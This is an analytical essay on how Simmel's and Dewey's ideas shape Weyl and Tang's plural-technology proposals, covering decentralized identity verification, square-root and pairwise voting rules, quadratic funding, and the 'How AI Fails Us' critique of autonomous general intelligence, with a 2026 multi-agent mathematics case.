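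## 2019 to 2024: Simmel's circles in digital identity and voting rules

Ostrom found that long-lasting communities know who their members are. Farmers on a Valencian canal can see who is taking water, but the organisers of an online vote often can't tell whether a hundred accounts belong to a hundred people or to one. Computer scientists call the creation of many false identities a Sybil attack. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why such attacks threaten the voting and funding rules that Weyl helped to design. Those rules favour support from many people over equally strong support from one, so a cheat gains by splitting one donation among many accounts.

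Immorlica, Jackson and Weyl (2019), in *Verifying Identity as a Social Intersection*, proposed a defence that needs no central register. They observe that other people know most facts about a person, as parents know a child's birthdate, and that different people know different facts. In their abstract they credit the "web of trust" from cryptography and "social collateral" from economics, and do not mention Simmel. Weyl acknowledged the debt to Simmel within two months, in *Motivating The Case for Decentralized Social Identity* (Weyl, Geiger and Young, 2019), which attributes to Simmel the view that each of us is the intersection of our social groups. Siddarth and colleagues later traced the framework to three features of identity in Simmel's sociology: a person shares every part of their identity with other people, shares different parts with different people, and stands at so many intersections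 that a few are enough to identify them.

### What a witness puts at risk

*Intersectional Social Data* (Weyl, Young and Geiger, 2019) explains the scheme for general readers. Each participant keeps a "digital journal" of facts about their life, which only they can see in full. They also record who else has a copy of each fact, and score how much they trust each person they know. The score, called credit, is roughly the amount of money they would lend that person.

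Suppose Malik wants to prove to a stranger where he was last weekend. His phone requests confirmation from the phones of people who were with him. The stranger may not know any of these witnesses, but may know someone who does, so the stranger's phone searches for chains of trust that lead to them.

A chain can support a claim only as large as the smallest amount of trust along it. If the stranger trusts Ana with 50 units and Ana trusts a witness with 30, the chain can support a claim worth 30. A second chain through different people might support another 20, making 50 in total. But if both chains pass through one friend whom the stranger trusts with only 30, the total cannot exceed 30, however many witnesses there are.

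When the stranger accepts the claim, they put a hold on the credit that supported it, so nobody can use it twice. If the claim proves true, the hold ends and the credit grows. If it is false, the stranger cancels the credit they gave their friend, who cancels the credit they gave the next person, and so on down to the witness. A witness who lies therefore loses the trust of people they know. Each person deals only with their own contacts, so no central authority has to settle the dispute.

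This is also why fake identities are hard to exploit. A cheat can easily create a thousand accounts that vouch for one another, but a stranger's trust can reach them only through their links to real people. If those links carry 30 units, the thousand accounts can together support claims worth only 30 units, and they lose some of that capacity if a lie is discovered. Weyl and colleagues therefore treat credit as a limit on how much a claim can safely be worth, not as the probability that it is true. A claim may have enough credit to let someone post a message but not enough to release a large payment.

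Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, doubts that links to real people are so hard to get. Many users of social networks accept any request to connect, and an attacker can link each fake account to a different set of these users so that the fakes don't form a suspicious cluster. Some schemes therefore require people to stake money on their contacts. Ford objects that a stake high enough to deter cheats excludes poor people, while one that most people can afford is a minor expense for a rich attacker. The objection still partly applies to Weyl's credit, although it is not money, because someone with few friends, or friends too poor to lend much, starts with less credit than an equally real person with wealthy friends.

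### Nobody can vouch for an absence

Ford has a more basic objection to asking friends who is genuine. They can confirm that an account belongs to you, but not that you have no other account. Similarly, your colleagues can confirm that you play the piano if they have heard you, but they can't confirm that you don't play it, because you may play only at home.

The 2019 scheme largely avoids this problem by comparing people's records. Weyl and colleagues imagine an election organiser who asks each voter to prove where they were at 50 of 70 random moments in the past decade. Suppose that everyone faces the same 70 moments. Two accounts that each answer for 50 of them must both answer for at least

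50 + 50 − 70 = 30

of the same moments. A person can be in only one place at a time, so two accounts with honest witnesses and the same owner would give the same location at least 30 times. To limit how much the organiser learns, Immorlica and colleagues use Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact summary of a list that can show that an item is definitely absent or probably present, without setting out the list itself.

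The test assumes that different people have been in different places. Two monks in one monastery, or a couple who live and work together, might share most of the 30 locations, and the organiser could mistake them for one person. In Simmel's terms, their circles hardly cross. The test is most reliable for people who live the way Simmel associated with the modern city.

Weyl and colleagues say the 50 locations would tell the organiser almost nothing about the voter, who would not have to give a name. That is too optimistic if the organiser sees the locations themselves. The test works because nobody else was in all those places, so anyone with a telephone company's records could use the same answers to identify the voter. Ford makes a similar point about networks of friends, whose pattern is often distinctive enough to identify people even after someone has removed the names.

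Ford also defends a right to several identities. A person may want to keep a hobby, a belief or a love affair from colleagues, and doing so harms nobody as long as they vote only once. Weyl and his co-authors partly agree, citing journalists covering the drug war in Mexico, who may need two online identities to stay alive.

Ford prefers "pseudonym parties", where people gather in many places at the same time and everyone who attends receives one anonymous token. Nobody can be in two places at once, so nobody gets two tokens, and the organisers need not know anything else about them. But people have to keep attending, which is hard for those who live far away. Still, the method shows that one person, one vote is possible without collecting data about social circles. Such data becomes useful when people also need to prove other things, such as their age or training.

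### *Plurality* on redundancy and recovery

*Plurality*'s chapter *Identity and Personhood* takes up the idea after criticising systems that identify people by their bodies. India's Aadhaar programme recorded the fingerprints and irises of nearly the whole population. When officials use these for everyday checks, they can link a person's activities across many parts of life. Worldcoin, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans a person's iris only to open an account. This reveals less about the person, but the account can then be sold or stolen.

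Weyl and Tang would rely instead on what other people know. Someone who needs to prove their age could turn to old friends, a school, a doctor or a government office. This redundancy limits the damage one corrupt or careless witness can do, and a person can add more witnesses when the stakes are higher. Redundancy also protects against new technology. An advance in printing might defeat every iris scanner at once, but it is unlikely to corrupt both a school's records and a friend's memory.

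The same approach could help people who lose the digital key to an account. They would choose five friends or institutions in advance, any three of whom could restore it. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each of the five, independently of the others. The chance of deceiving at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or a little under 1%. But if all five are members of one family who believe whatever the others believe, the chance is still 10%. Weyl and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that attackers could trick friends into helping them. The chapter therefore suggests choosing people from separate parts of one's life, who are unlikely to work together against one's interests. Here Simmel's distinction between crossing and nested circles has a direct practical use.

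Verification also needs some overlap between people's institutions. In the chapter's example, each of ten billion people has ties to 100 institutions that can vouch for them. If there were 300 such institutions and people joined them at random, two strangers would have about 33 in common (100 × 100 ÷ 300). The chapter's hoped-for number is around 100,000, which would reduce the average to 0.1. The chapter addresses this by noting that people who meet are rarely random strangers, and by letting institutions vouch for one another. This is reasonable, but vouching between institutions makes everyone depend on institutions they have never dealt with, and a few of the best-connected ones could become as powerful as the central registers they were supposed to replace.

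### Does the record violate secrecy?

People who belong to several circles depend on the discretion that Simmel described, but a digital journal gathers all their memberships in one place. Weyl and Tang accept that this is a problem. Most people don't mind a friend knowing where they were on Saturday, but they might mind if the friend's phone confirmed it to a bank.

Their reply draws on "contextual integrity", the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should stay in the social setting for which people intended it. A first kiss, for example, belongs to both partners. One partner would be wrong to publicise it, but erasing it from the other's memory would also be a violation. On this view, privacy largely means protecting groups' own rules about what their members may pass on. This is quite close to Simmel, who did not think people should conceal everything from everyone.

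Weyl and colleagues add that under their design no company or ministry would hold the whole record, so investigators trying to reconstruct a suspect's movements would have to ask people in several communities, some of whom might refuse. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, likewise argues that digital credentials can let people prove their standing without revealing their names in public.

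These are good answers to the fear of a central database, but they work less well when someone with power over a person asks that person for the data. The chapter opens with the story of Mulu, a climate refugee applying for asylum in Europe. An official asks her to consent to questions about whether she is a threat and whether she could be productive. Her phone then produces praise from 76 sources for the schools she built, 41 signed testimonials to her character and the approval of most of her professional peers, and the official admits her and her daughters. Weyl and Tang present this scene as hopeful, but Mulu can hardly refuse, and a shy person who had built no schools might need asylum just as badly. Good encryption would not help either of them, because the official gets the record by asking for it.

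Giving groups control over shared facts causes a different problem, because a group that controls what its members can prove has much the same power over them as Simmel's secret societies. Under the 2019 scheme, a person can tell anyone anything, but strangers will believe it only if others who know the fact confirm it. Weyl and colleagues see this as a way for a community to enforce its own standards of disclosure. But an employee who wanted to report abuse might need confirmation from the colleagues who were hiding it.

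### Real people under one person's control

Even a perfect test of who is human would not ensure that people act independently. Idena, a blockchain network that launched in August 2019, had all its members solve picture puzzles at the same time about every two weeks. It was very hard for one person to solve two sets in the time allowed, so almost every account had a separate person behind it. By 2020 Idena had validated about 4,000 identities and was paying members the equivalent of $50 to $60 a month. Siddarth and colleagues praised the design but warned that people might start to sell their identities.

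Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that something like this happened on Idena, where hidden pools of accounts soon formed. A few were cooperative, but "puppeteers" controlled most of them and at best paid the real people to come back and prove their uniqueness. After a crisis in May 2022, Idena changed its rules so that doubling a stake less than doubled the gain. Idena's troubles show that one decision-maker can control the accounts of a thousand real people, but not that the 2019 scheme would fail, because Idena didn't use chains of credit. Weyl and Tang respond to this kind of problem with a correlation discount, which gives less weight to people who tend to agree or who belong to the same groups.

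### The square-root rule

The usual argument for the discount begins with voters who decide by tossing a coin. Let each of *N* voters choose +1 for yes or −1 for no, with equal probability and independently of everyone else. Call voter *i*'s choice *x*ᵢ and the sum of all the votes *S*. The average of *S* is zero, because yes and no votes tend to cancel out. To find how far *S* usually is from zero, square it and take the average:

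average of *S*² = (sum of the averages of *x*ᵢ²) + (sum of the averages of *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ over all pairs *i* ≠ *j*).

Each *x*ᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is *N*. The second is zero, because independent voters agree as often as they disagree. The typical size of *S* is therefore √*N*. With 10,000 voters it is 100, so a bloc of 100 people who all vote the same way has about as much influence as 10,000 independent voters.

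Weyl and Tang conclude that a bloc of *N* voters should get only √*N* votes, while independent votes should count in full. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin compares this with federal systems in which large states get more votes than small ones, but not in proportion to their population. Under the square-root rule, a state of ten million people would have about 3,162 votes, while ten separate states of one million would have 1,000 each, or 10,000 in total.

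The result depends heavily on the voters being independent. If every pair of voters has the same correlation *r*, the average of *S*² is *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*, which gives the following figures for 10,000 voters.

| Correlation between any two voters | How often they agree | Typical size of *S* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 50.005% | 141 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 1,005 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 3,164 |
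| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

A tendency to agree that is too slight for any two voters to notice makes the whole group ten times as influential. Real voters don't choose independently, as if by tossing coins. If they did, a state with 100 times as many voters would have percentage margins a tenth as wide, but large American states have had close presidential results only slightly more often than small ones. The correct discount for a real group lies somewhere between none and the full square root, and finding it requires measuring the correlation between members' votes.

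The model also assumes that voters have no reason to prefer either side. If each of the 10,000 votes independently with a 51% chance of voting yes, the average margin is 200 votes, twice the typical random variation. People may agree because they have looked at the same evidence and judged it well, and a rule based only on their agreement can't distinguish this from obedience.

### Buterin's voting by pairs

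The rule also requires information about who is connected to whom. Buterin points out that if officials judged connections from people's Twitter posts, voters would write posts to make themselves look independent, and might use bots to help. He proposes having people vote on several issues at once and working out the connections from their votes. Every pair of voters shares one vote, which the system divides equally among the issues on which the two agree.

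In Buterin's example, Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, while David and Eve agree only in opposing proposal C. These votes produce the totals that Buterin gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Alice | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Charlie | yes | yes | yes | no |
| David | yes | no | no | yes |
| Eve | no | yes | no | no |

Counting heads, C passes by 3 to 2. Counting pairs, Alice and Bob agree on four issues and so give a quarter of a vote to each. Charlie agrees with Alice on three issues, and with Bob on the same three, so each of these pairs gives C a third. The total in favour is

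1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/12.

David and Eve agree on nothing else, so their whole vote counts against C, which loses by 1 to 11/12.

Buterin argues that disguise would require a large sacrifice under this rule, because people who control many accounts want them all to vote the same way. But the size of the sacrifice depends on how much they care about the other issues. Suppose that Charlie switches to no on A, which is going to pass anyway. Charlie now agrees with Alice on only two issues, and with Bob on the same two, so each of those pairs gives C half a vote. C gets 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5/4 and passes, so Charlie's insincere vote on A restores the influence lost under the rule without changing any other result.

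Adding accounts also works, because four identical accounts form six pairs and each pair gives C a quarter of a vote, for a total of 1.5. Buterin acknowledges a similar weakness in the funding version, where the money an attacker can extract grows with the square of the number of accounts. He says that finding the best possible rule is an open research problem. Voting by pairs therefore reduces the damage from false identities, but a voting system still needs to keep them out.

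### Funding that depends on groups

Quadratic funding, which Buterin invented with Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, uses a pool of matching money to support projects that benefit many people. An administrator takes the square root of each donation, adds up the roots and squares the total. A project receives $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. The rule works well in theory when donors act independently, but two donors who collude can extract an unlimited amount.

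Weyl and colleagues suggested a remedy in 2019. The administrator would limit the matching money for any set of donors according to the total trust that reached them, so donors who all relied on one chain of trust would receive less than those who relied on many. Weyl and colleagues hoped this would also reward projects that connect separate groups. They admitted that the rule might encourage people to suppress their connections, and left that problem to later research.

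In 2022 Joel Miller, Weyl and Leon Erichsen developed plural funding rules that use group membership. In a simple example, the administrator adds up the donations within each group before taking square roots, so each group counts as one donor.

| How the 100 donors of $1 are grouped | Project receives |
|---|---:|
| 100 groups of one | $10,000 |
| 4 groups of 25 | $400 |
| 1 group of 100 | $100 |

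Donors who belong to several groups make this harder. Suppose the 100 members of a choir also form a union, and each donor's dollar counts half towards the choir and half towards the union. The project now receives (√50 + √50)² = $200. With ten clubs that all have the same members, it would receive $1,000, even though the donors would be no more diverse. A sound rule has to account for how far groups share members, as Breiger did with his matrices, and not just count the groups.

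The social network X, formerly Twitter, already uses a related set of rules at scale. Its Community Notes system lets users write corrections to posts, and displays those that get high ratings from people who disagree about most other notes. The idea suits this setting because a poor note does limited harm and people can replace it. The system's popularity doesn't show that similar rules would work well for spending money or passing laws. Despite all the work on mechanisms, Buterin thinks formal rules account for only about 20% of whether governance succeeds, and the discussion beforehand for the rest.

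### Close-knit minorities

If 100 families who live beside a polluted river and worship together all oppose a new factory, the square-root rule turns their 100 votes into 10, so 11 unconnected people who slightly prefer the factory could defeat them. The families agree because the same thing is happening to all of them, and Dewey would call them a public. The discount would weaken them just as they found one another.

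Weyl and Tang can reply that the discount is greater for large groups. Against a united majority of 10,000, the families would have 1% as many votes in an ordinary election, but 10% as many under the square-root rule (10 votes against 100). Small communities therefore gain influence compared with large blocs, though they lose it compared with people who have no group.

Buterin's rule gives a different answer because it depends on how people vote, not which group they belong to. If the families disagree about schools, taxes and everything else, each pair can give its whole vote to the river. The rule sharply discounts only the votes of people who agree about nearly everything, such as the members of a strict religious community. Buterin describes its target as a mass of people who might as well be one person, since they get the same information and believe the same things. That may fairly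 describe some online crowds, but it is a poor reason to discount a community whose members have thought about their beliefs and kept them.

Weyl's point about shared mistakes supports the discount when people are voting on a question of fact. But people also vote to protect their interests, and when 100 voters have the same illness, each of them suffers from it. Discounting their votes because they agree treats the overlap in what they know as if it reduced what each of them stands to lose.

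### How the book's Simmel compares with the original

The chapter *Connected Society* in *Plurality* contains the paraphrase of Simmel that Buterin quotes at length. According to this paraphrase, people in simple societies spend most of their lives among kin, who largely define them. People in cities work with one circle, worship with another and pursue politics with a third. As their circles multiply, they come to feel unique but also misunderstood.

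Most of this paraphrase is accurate, including the point about loneliness. But it goes directly from the kin group to the city, omitting the medieval circles that nested inside one another, which were Simmel's evidence that people can belong to many groups without becoming distinctive. Buterin restores the contrast with two diagrams, one of concentric circles and one of intersecting circles.

The book also says that the individual "becomes divided among many loyalties and thus dividual", and attributes this irony to Simmel. It cites no passage for "dividual", which is best read as the book's own word. The word also shifts the meaning by suggesting a person made of parts, whereas Simmel thought that competing loyalties could strengthen a person's sense of being one self as they struggled to remain whole.

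*Plurality* places Simmel between an individualism it associates with Max Weber and libertarians and a collectivism it associates with Émile Durkheim and technocrats. This placement fits the book's scheme of three programmes better than it fits Simmel, whose politics leaned towards an aristocratic individualism.

The most serious departure from Simmel is the identity chapter's claim that socially shared data "cover almost everything meaningful there is to know about a person". Simmel held that everyone is also something besides a member of society. By making this claim, Weyl and Tang drop one of his conditions without telling readers. An identity system doesn't need the claim, because memberships can identify a person without describing the whole of them.

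They also use only part of what Simmel wrote about secrecy. *Connected Society* cites his essay on secrecy to explain how shared secrets help a new group form and act together. It does not mention the discretion that lets one person keep several circles apart, which is the part that matters most to anyone building an identity system. The later appeal to contextual integrity partly makes up for this, but that idea comes from Nissenbaum and protects the norms of groups more than the reserve of individuals.

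The identity designs are therefore partly faithful to Simmel. They apply his account of how crossing circles single people out, but leave out his reasons for not letting anyone see all the circles at once. The voting and funding rules draw on him much less. His work can help explain why people from different circles often see things differently, but the square root comes from the arithmetic of independent votes, and he never proposed that people who agree should count for less. Anyone who wants to replace one person, one vote with such a rule has to justify it to the voters who would lose by it, and Simmel's account of circles doesn't provide an argument for that.

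## 2021 to 2026: Dewey and the case against autonomous general intelligence

Designers of identity systems and voting rules took their picture of the person from Simmel's circles. Advocates of plural technology base their case against a single machine intelligence on the idea that intelligence is social, which is much closer to Dewey. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest version of this case. Divya Siddarth, who had earlier surveyed defences against Sybil attacks, wrote it with Weyl, Allen, the sociologist James Evans, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the AI scholar Kate Crawford and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. They argue that researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities at least as general as a person's, as the main goal of their field.

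### The argument of *How AI Fails Us*

Siddarth and colleagues criticize a programme of research and investment that they call "actually existing AI". The phrase echoes "actually existing socialism", a term for what communist states did as opposed to what socialist theory promised. They take the programme's aims from its leaders' words. OpenAI's mission statement referred to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted to solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else, and Yann LeCun of Facebook wanted human-level AI. Siddarth and colleagues find three commitments in these statements and the practice behind them: competition with humans, autonomy from human input, and centralization of money and decisions in a small group of engineers.

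Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The leading laboratories measure progress by how far a machine can match or beat people while working without them.
2. This measure steers investment towards replacing workers and away from tools that would let them do new things.
3. Intelligence belongs mainly to social and cultural systems, not to isolated individuals.
4. Designers who aim for autonomy therefore misunderstand what makes intelligence work. They also build systems that pursue whatever the designers chose to measure, with few people in a position to correct them.
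5. A machine looks more autonomous when fewer people help to make it, so the programme puts a great deal of money under the control of very few people.
6. Small groups that try to direct a whole society lack the information to do it well, and they impose their own values.
7. Other approaches have already produced valuable technology, such as the personal computer, the internet and Wikipedia.

They conclude that researchers and funders should shift their efforts from autonomous general intelligence to many different approaches that help people work together.

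The premise about social intelligence matters less to this argument than its prominence suggests. Someone could reject it and still worry about displaced workers and concentrated power. The evidence for concentration is a comparison with Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. Microsoft invested $1 billion in one year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, or nearly $7 million per employee. Siddarth and colleagues calculate that Soviet investment per Gosplan employee was roughly the same in 1975. But any small team with a large budget would have a similar ratio, and Gosplan's power came from directing an entire economy without rivals.

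### Competing with workers

The economic evidence comes mostly from Acemoglu's work with Pascual Restrepo. New technology displaces workers when machines take over their tasks, and reinstates them when it creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In the United States the two effects roughly balanced between 1947 and 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Displacement then became the larger effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50% and 70% of the rise in wage inequality to automation.

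Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that this automation did not use the tools people now call AI, and link it to an earlier tradition of robotics. The figures therefore show that automation can hurt workers, but not that research on general intelligence had already done so by 2021.

They expect harm because the effect of improving a machine depends on how close it is to human level. A machine that performs far worse than a person replaces nobody, so improving it helps whoever uses it. As it approaches human level, employers start to replace workers with a machine that is barely better than they were, so society gains little in return for the lost jobs. Once the machine is far ahead, further improvements raise output without displacing many more people. A laboratory that aims at human parity is therefore aiming at the least useful point. This reasoning has less force against a laboratory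 that passes quickly through parity, as the leading ones hoped to do, although the workers it displaced on the way would still need an income.

### Goodhart's law and central planning

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Social networks maximized engagement and so promoted outrage. Siddarth and colleagues deny that greed fully explains this. They argue that engineers used clicks because they were easy to count, though clicks are a poor guide even to long-term profit.

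A simple model shows how quickly this can go wrong. Suppose that a post's click score is its usefulness plus its power to provoke, and that the two vary independently in a bell-shaped pattern. If they vary equally, half of a high-scoring post's advantage comes from usefulness, on average. If provocation has three times the standard deviation, the share falls to

1 ÷ (1 + 3²) = 10%.

A post that scores 10 points above average is then typically 1 point more useful and 9 points more provocative. If each point of provocation does at least an eighth as much harm as a point of usefulness does good, promoting such posts leaves readers worse off.

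Ranking posts to maximize clicks has the same result whether one program does it or ten thousand do it together. Goodhart's law is therefore an argument against targets that nobody can revise. It counts against a single optimizing intelligence because such a system has a fixed objective, and it would count equally against a large society of machines with a fixed objective.

Siddarth and colleagues prefer systems with limited tasks and close ties to the people around them. They credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with a step in this direction for proposing that machines should remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with humans. They point out that such a machine is no longer very autonomous. If the humans are also uncertain, and learn what they want by talking to one another, then designing the machine partly means designing how they talk. Dewey would have recognised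 this view, because he expected people to revise their goals as well as their methods.

Siddarth and colleagues compare an AI elite to Soviet central planners, who could not see all the details on the ground and so depended in practice on decisions made elsewhere. They think the elite would fail in the same way, and they rewrite OpenAI's mission as a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit everyone. They add that nobody can write down most goals completely. For example, a catalogue of 100 courses has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations, so no computer could store a separate value for each, even for one student.

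That limit applies equally to markets, committees and students choosing their own courses. A planner doesn't need a complete list of preferences to do better than the existing arrangement, and machines keep getting better at gathering and using information. The argument about knowledge may therefore weaken as AI improves. Siddarth and colleagues also object that central planners formalize their own values to everyone else's detriment, an objection that does not depend on how much the planners know.

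### Complementarity, participation and mutualism

Siddarth and colleagues propose replacing the programme's three commitments with complementarity, participation and mutualism. Complementarity means designing technology to extend what people and organisations can do. Participation means involving people in choosing goals as well as achieving them, and paying them for the data and labour that AI systems use. Mutualism means letting varied technologies and institutions build on one another. It also requires developers to measure how each technology redistributes wealth and power.

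The paper's best example of complementarity is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Computers already did this better than people, and the predictions help medical researchers with work that still needs human judgment. But AlphaFold came from DeepMind, one of the three centralized laboratories the paper criticizes. A small, rich group can evidently build a tool that complements other people's work, so complementarity doesn't by itself spread power.

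They say they cannot measure the overall value of their alternative, partly because existing programmes don't try to measure value of this kind. Instead they cite individual successes such as Wikipedia, which by one estimate accounts for nearly half the value of Google's searches on a budget several orders of magnitude smaller than Google's. These examples show that cooperative projects can be very productive, but not that moving money from general AI to such projects would produce more successes.

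Acemoglu still held much of this view five years later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports his estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.55% over a decade, and his hope for AI that lets workers do things they could not do before. Acemoglu also said that people follow OpenAI and Anthropic "because we haven't articulated a reasonable alternative". *How AI Fails Us* was an attempt to articulate one, so his remark implies that it had fallen short.

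### Dewey in a footnote

*How AI Fails Us* mentions Dewey once, in its tenth footnote. There, Siddarth and colleagues write that psychologists from Dewey to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have shown that human motivation and basic reasoning arise from social interaction. They cite *The Philosophy of John Dewey* (1939) and list Dewey as its author, but Paul Arthur Schilpp edited the book, the first volume of the Library of Living Philosophers. It consists mostly of essays about Dewey by other philosophers, along with a biography and Dewey's reply to his critics. The footnote gives no page number, so readers cannot tell which passage or writer is meant to support the claim.

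Dewey held roughly this view, and *The Public and Its Problems* would have been a better source for it. Simmel and Ostrom do not appear in the reference list. Siddarth and colleagues mention the "polycentric" governance of Wikipedia and open-source software, but cite nobody for the term. The paper shares ideas with Dewey without engaging with his texts, so readers have to work out for themselves where it departs from him.

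### Does social intelligence require decentralized control?

"Intelligence is social" can mean that people learn to think by dealing with others, or that a capable system has many interacting parts. Neither claim implies that many independent people must control the system. An army depends on language, shared memory and a complex division of labour, all of which are social, but it has a single command. To argue from social intelligence to decentralized AI, Siddarth and colleagues would also need to claim that no single organisation can contain the society that intelligence requires.

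They suggest one reason to believe this in a footnote. Every computing system has limits, so it will usually gain by communicating with other systems. But a company can create or rent those other systems and keep control of what they work on.

*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), a study of debate between language models, starts from Mercier and Sperber's theory that people reason mainly by exchanging arguments, but takes it in a different direction from *How AI Fails Us*. If such reasoning doesn't depend on biology, researchers may be able to reproduce it with machines alone. In theory, a large enough group of ordinary agents could match one "super-agent" with perfect knowledge.

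Size is not enough, however. Suppose that 101 agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, a result that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Now suppose that the agents are copies of one model, and that on half the questions they all give the same answer. The majority's accuracy falls to

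0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 98% = 79%,

and no number of further copies can raise it above 80%. This is a good reason to want different kinds of models, but one company could train several kinds. Separate owners might produce more variety because each looks for what the others have missed, or less because they all imitate the leader. Siddarth and colleagues would need evidence on that question, and their claims about the nature of intelligence can't supply it.

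### Ten thousand agents under one company

In September 2026 OpenAI showed that one company can run a very productive society of agents. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. The agents proved that it need not, because a smooth outside force can make the fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time.

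OpenAI's staff organised the work in stages:

1. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution.
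3. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.
4. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or about 270 each. They also produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, which suggests that the agents worked for long stretches between messages.

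This is strong evidence that intelligence benefits from social organisation. The agents divided up the work and also depended on people outside the company. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof drew heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, though only with a force that was not smooth. The agents found a way to keep the force smooth. But the same episode shows that social intelligence does not imply decentralized control, since OpenAI chose the problem, assigned the agents and decided which ideas to pass between groups.

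Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in June that current models could not make non-obvious connections across domains. Within three months, a newer model had solved a problem about fluids that had defeated mathematicians for about 90 years. That result also refutes the claim that the pursuit of autonomous intelligence is unproductive. Testing the narrower claim that automation does little for most workers' pay requires different evidence, because a theorem about fluids has no direct effect on wages.

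Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for a centrally run system. The problem had a precise official statement, so nobody needed to find out what millions of people wanted. Goodhart's law also applied only weakly, because a proof that passes the check is very nearly what mathematicians wanted. According to Quanta Magazine, humans still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what they intended. Housing policy has no such statement, and the people it affects disagree about what would count as a solution, so the arguments from Goodhart's law and central planning are stronger there.

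The agents also lacked a share in choosing the goal, which Siddarth and colleagues require of participation. OpenAI's staff could move them to another problem or replace their model with a newer version at any time, so the agents were not governed as a society, even though they divided up work like one.

### Who controls the tools

The Navier–Stokes result makes the objection about power more pressing. Few universities could have made the same attempt. Quanta Magazine puts the cost of the computing at several million dollars, and nobody outside OpenAI could use the model.

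Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced related results with Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They had used models from several companies, including OpenAI, and had a computer-checked proof about frictionless fluids by 22 August. Their work shows that a small team can do frontier research with AI tools, as advocates of complementarity would hope. But relying on those tools also made them dependent on a company that could compete with them.

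Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from his and Alpöge's work with its products. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. In its announcement, OpenAI did not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster also says that OpenAI employees asked him that question at a meeting on 6 September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use the leading laboratories' tools for unpublished work.

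The dispute shows how little an outsider can check when one company owns the tool, keeps the records and competes for the same discovery, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI took anything. An independent body with access to those records could help settle such disputes without anyone abandoning general AI. This remedy is much more modest than the one in *How AI Fails Us*, and it doesn't require a theory of what intelligence is.

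### From social technologies to societies of agents

James Evans, who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, has continued to develop its view of intelligence. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which he wrote with Farrell, Gopnik and others, compares large models with print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use knowledge that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, summarises countless facts about production that no buyer needs to understand. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly draws on thousands of earlier applicants.

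Such summaries leave things out. Farrell and colleagues recall that central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables before 2008 and paid little attention to housing, where the crisis was building. Large models are likewise most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare ones. This should worry anyone who shares Dewey's concern for groups that have not yet recognised themselves as publics. People with a new problem have written little about it, so a model may be least helpful when they are trying to find out what is happening to them.

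Farrell and colleagues suggest building "society-like" groups of different models that debate one another. They also warn that concentrated ownership may let a few companies keep most of the benefits. Print gained editors and libel laws, and markets gained deposit insurance, because people fought for them over long periods. This is a stronger argument for a plural order than the one in *How AI Fails Us*, because it treats decentralization as something people have to bring about politically rather than as a consequence of what intelligence is.

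Later developments have undermined another of their claims. In March 2025 they wrote that large models resembled intelligent agents no more than library catalogues did, and that making the models bigger would not change this. By September 2026 agents based on such models were running code, criticising one another's attempts and discovering new mathematics. The comparison with markets and print can still hold, because an agent that acts on its own may be a means of using other people's knowledge. But a policy that treated these models as catalogues would be inadequate.

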